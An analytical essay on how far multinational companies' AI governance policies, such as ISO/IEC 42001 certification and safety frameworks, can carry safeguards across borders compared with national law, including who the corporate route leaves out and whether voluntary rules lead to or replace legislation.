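Companies cite ISO/IEC 42001 far more readily than they pay for an audit against it. In a survey reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 36% of organisations named the standard as an influence on how they use AI responsibly. The share with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year, so companies are clearly quick to adopt written policies.

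### Is the case for companies right?

There are three partly true reasons to expect companies to move faster than national law: one decision at the top binds every unit, nobody has to win a vote in parliament, and shared systems carry the rule to every office.

A single corporate decision can legally bind every unit and still leave each one to decide whether to act. Iberdrola's softly worded policy, Millicom's majority stake in TIGO Guatemala and the AI charter for more than 50 business units each show the limits of such a decision.

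Companies can act without a legislature, but they often wait for one. In Stanford HAI's survey, the GDPR was the most cited regulatory influence on responsible AI, named by 60% of respondents. Multinationals raised the pay of guards and cleaners abroad because a government at home had raised the minimum wage, and companies spent longer checking acquisitions in corrupt countries once American prosecutors began seriously enforcing a neglected bribery law. If that pattern holds for AI, the speed of the corporate route will depend partly on how quickly parent companies pass on legal requirements to their foreign operations.

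Governments can also sometimes act without a legislature. While the three American bills were pending, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. An executive order of this kind can move about as fast as a board decision, but the next president can drop it.

The argument from shared systems is the most convincing. A developer can update a classifier for every country in a week, which no legislature could match. But this argument holds only for practices that engineers can build into the system. Local practices such as the loan review probably take closer to AstraZeneca's timetable of a year or more, which is about as long as governments allow between passing a law and applying it.

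### Withdrawing a rule

A parent company can drop a rule as quickly as it can issue one. Anthropic published five versions of its scaling policy in under five months, and the bank's head office could cancel the loan review by email on a Friday, perhaps without anyone outside the company noticing. Applicants refused on Monday would have no way of knowing that a person would have read their files the week before.

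Laws are more durable than company practices, though less durable than they appear. President Trump suspended most foreign-bribery enforcement with one order, but the statute remained in force and prosecutors resumed using it within months. The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules at the last minute, but the delay required an amending law, which was debated in public, and companies could plan around the new date.

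A parent company can make its rule harder to withdraw. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate helps a little, because an auditor returns every year and would notice if a procedure had been dropped. A contractual promise to customers is stronger. If the bank's loan contracts gave every applicant the right to a human review, the subsidiary couldn't drop the review for those applicants without breaking the contract. Few companies have an incentive to write that clause, since it would let courts enforce an internal policy.

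### How much AI is inside the corporate route?

The corporate route covers a large share of frontier model development. A handful of multinationals build most of the strongest closed models, and the leading American ones publish safety frameworks. Coverage is incomplete because several strong open-weight models come from Chinese companies that have not signed the EU's Code of Practice.

The corporate route covers a much smaller share of AI use at work. Nobody seems to have measured that share, but a rough estimate is 3% to 20%. The OECD estimated that multinationals, including their operations at home, provided about a quarter of the world's jobs in 2014. In a survey by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 13% of large companies publicly followed a formal framework for governing AI. If AI use is distributed the way jobs are, and 13% of multinationals have strong rules, the corporate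 route covers 0.25 × 0.13, or about 3%, of AI use at work. The figure rises to 20% if multinationals account for half of all AI use at work, because large firms adopt it sooner, and 40% of them have strong rules, including some they haven't published.

The 20% figure is too high as a measure of cross-border reach because it includes head-office staff, whom a company's rules can reach without crossing a border. Counting every company with any AI policy would raise the figure above 40%, but that would only measure whether companies have written policies.

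Even in Europe, many companies that use AI are outside multinational groups. *ISO/IEC 42001*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, reports that 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025. The EU has roughly 1.5 million enterprises with ten or more staff, so around 300,000 of them used AI, and most of those are too small to have a foreign subsidiary or parent.

### Who is left out?

Local firms are the largest group the corporate route misses. A lender in Dhaka with no foreign owner receives no AI safety policy from abroad, and it may not be able to afford certification instead. In 1999, certification to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, cost from about $50,000 for a small firm to over $200,000 for a large one. The safeguards in any hosted model the lender uses will not detect unfairness in its loan scores.

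State bodies have no parent company, so a welfare office or tax authority can make decisions about millions of people with software that no head office has examined. Vietnam's law requires agencies that run high-risk AI systems to write an impact assessment and publish it, except for state secrets. It also requires whoever uses a high-risk system to compensate people the system harms, even when the user followed all the rules. No company policy in the earlier sections offers the public anything similar. The law exempts systems used only for defence and security, and no company policy will cover those either.

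People who run open models on their own machines are beyond both the developer's filters and any employer's policy. The law can reach them in principle, but only if someone finds out what they are doing.

Outsourced data workers are an unusual case because they help make the safeguards that companies carry across borders. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an American outsourcing company, to label text for a toxic-content detector that OpenAI used to make ChatGPT safer. Sama's staff in Kenya read and categorized descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while the contract rate paid to Sama was $12.50 an hour. Some described lasting distress. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health support. Sama ended the work early, in February 2022.

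The filter is a good example of a built-in practice because it protects users in every country where the chatbot runs. The people who built it worked in Nairobi for a subsidiary of Sama, a multinational. OpenAI, whose safety standards they were serving, was Sama's client and had no authority over their manager beyond the contract. It could have set terms for pay and counselling in that contract, but many clients don't, since low pay is often the reason for outsourcing.

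Kenyan law has gone further than the clients' own policies in one related dispute. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed moderators who had reviewed Facebook posts for Sama to sue Meta in Kenya, although Meta argued that it had never employed them.

National law can also reach foreign developers that have no local office. According to the International Trade Administration, a foreign developer may have to appoint a representative in South Korea if it exceeds certain thresholds, such as an average of one million daily Korean users. The ministry can then send its questions to that representative.

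### A head start against a longer reach

The corporate route can work sooner than national law but reach fewer companies. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country has 100 lenders, and 20 of them belong to foreign groups that require a person to review loan refusals. After one year, 10 of those 20 are doing so. A law with the same requirement takes effect at the end of year three, and 40 of the 100 lenders obey it.

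The corporate route adds 10 lender-years of reviewing each year from the end of year one, and the law adds 40 a year from the end of year three. Because the law reaches four times as many lenders, it makes up the companies' two-year head start in eight months, when both totals are about 27 lender-years.

Suppose the government doesn't enforce the law, and only 14 lenders comply, the same share as among Bangladeshi factories before the clothing brands stepped in. The law would then need five years to catch up. If the 20 foreign banks make most of the country's loans, the corporate route also protects more applicants than a count of lenders suggests.

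### Do company rules prepare the way for law or replace it?

Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, two years before California made frameworks compulsory for large developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that laws on frontier AI should make developers implement and publish such frameworks. Legislators could require something they had already seen companies do, which saves time and makes it hard for the industry to say the duty is impossible. But the law also inherits the companies' choice of subject. California's is limited to catastrophes, like the frameworks it grew out of.

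Companies can also prefer a law that resembles what they already do. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that AWS praised South Korea for spending the first year of its AI Basic Act on guidance and called for AI rules based on international standards. AWS has been certified to one of those standards since 2024. Its advice may be sound, but a law based on those standards would cost AWS less than a competitor that had not yet adopted any of them.

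Australia is the clearest case of voluntary rules outlasting a plan for binding ones. In 2024 its government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and issued a voluntary safety standard for the interim. By late 2025, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains, the government had moved away from an EU-style regime and replaced the standard with new guidance, which is also voluntary. It is unclear whether companies' good behaviour persuaded ministers, because the government also wanted to encourage AI and thought existing laws could do much of what the guardrails were meant to do.

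American legislators have tried a similar exchange. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft that would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, alongside a voluntary federal programme for testing models. None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws, so that approach has lost support for now.

Berliner and Prakash are fairly optimistic about ISO 14001, but they cite an older warning about voluntary supervision. They hold that the scheme under which American investment banks volunteered for oversight by the Securities and Exchange Commission allowed the irregularities that led to the 2008 crash.

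Governments can also influence companies. Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that companies adopted ISO 14001 earliest in countries whose governments were committed to environmental protection, and that this advantage faded once the standard was established. Companies may likewise adopt more safety practices voluntarily in a country whose government takes AI safety seriously, even before it passes any law.

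Certificates seem to do the most good where governance and enforcement are strong. EVS's *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* summarises a study of 83 countries over more than two decades, in which more certificates went with lower emissions per unit of economic output, especially in such countries. Berliner and Prakash found evidence that foreign investors push for certificates where regulation is weak. If both findings carry over to AI, parent companies will require the most safety paperwork in the countries where it achieves the least. However, EVS sells standards, and the study shows only a correlation. Countries with good inspectors may have cleaner industry regardless of certificates.
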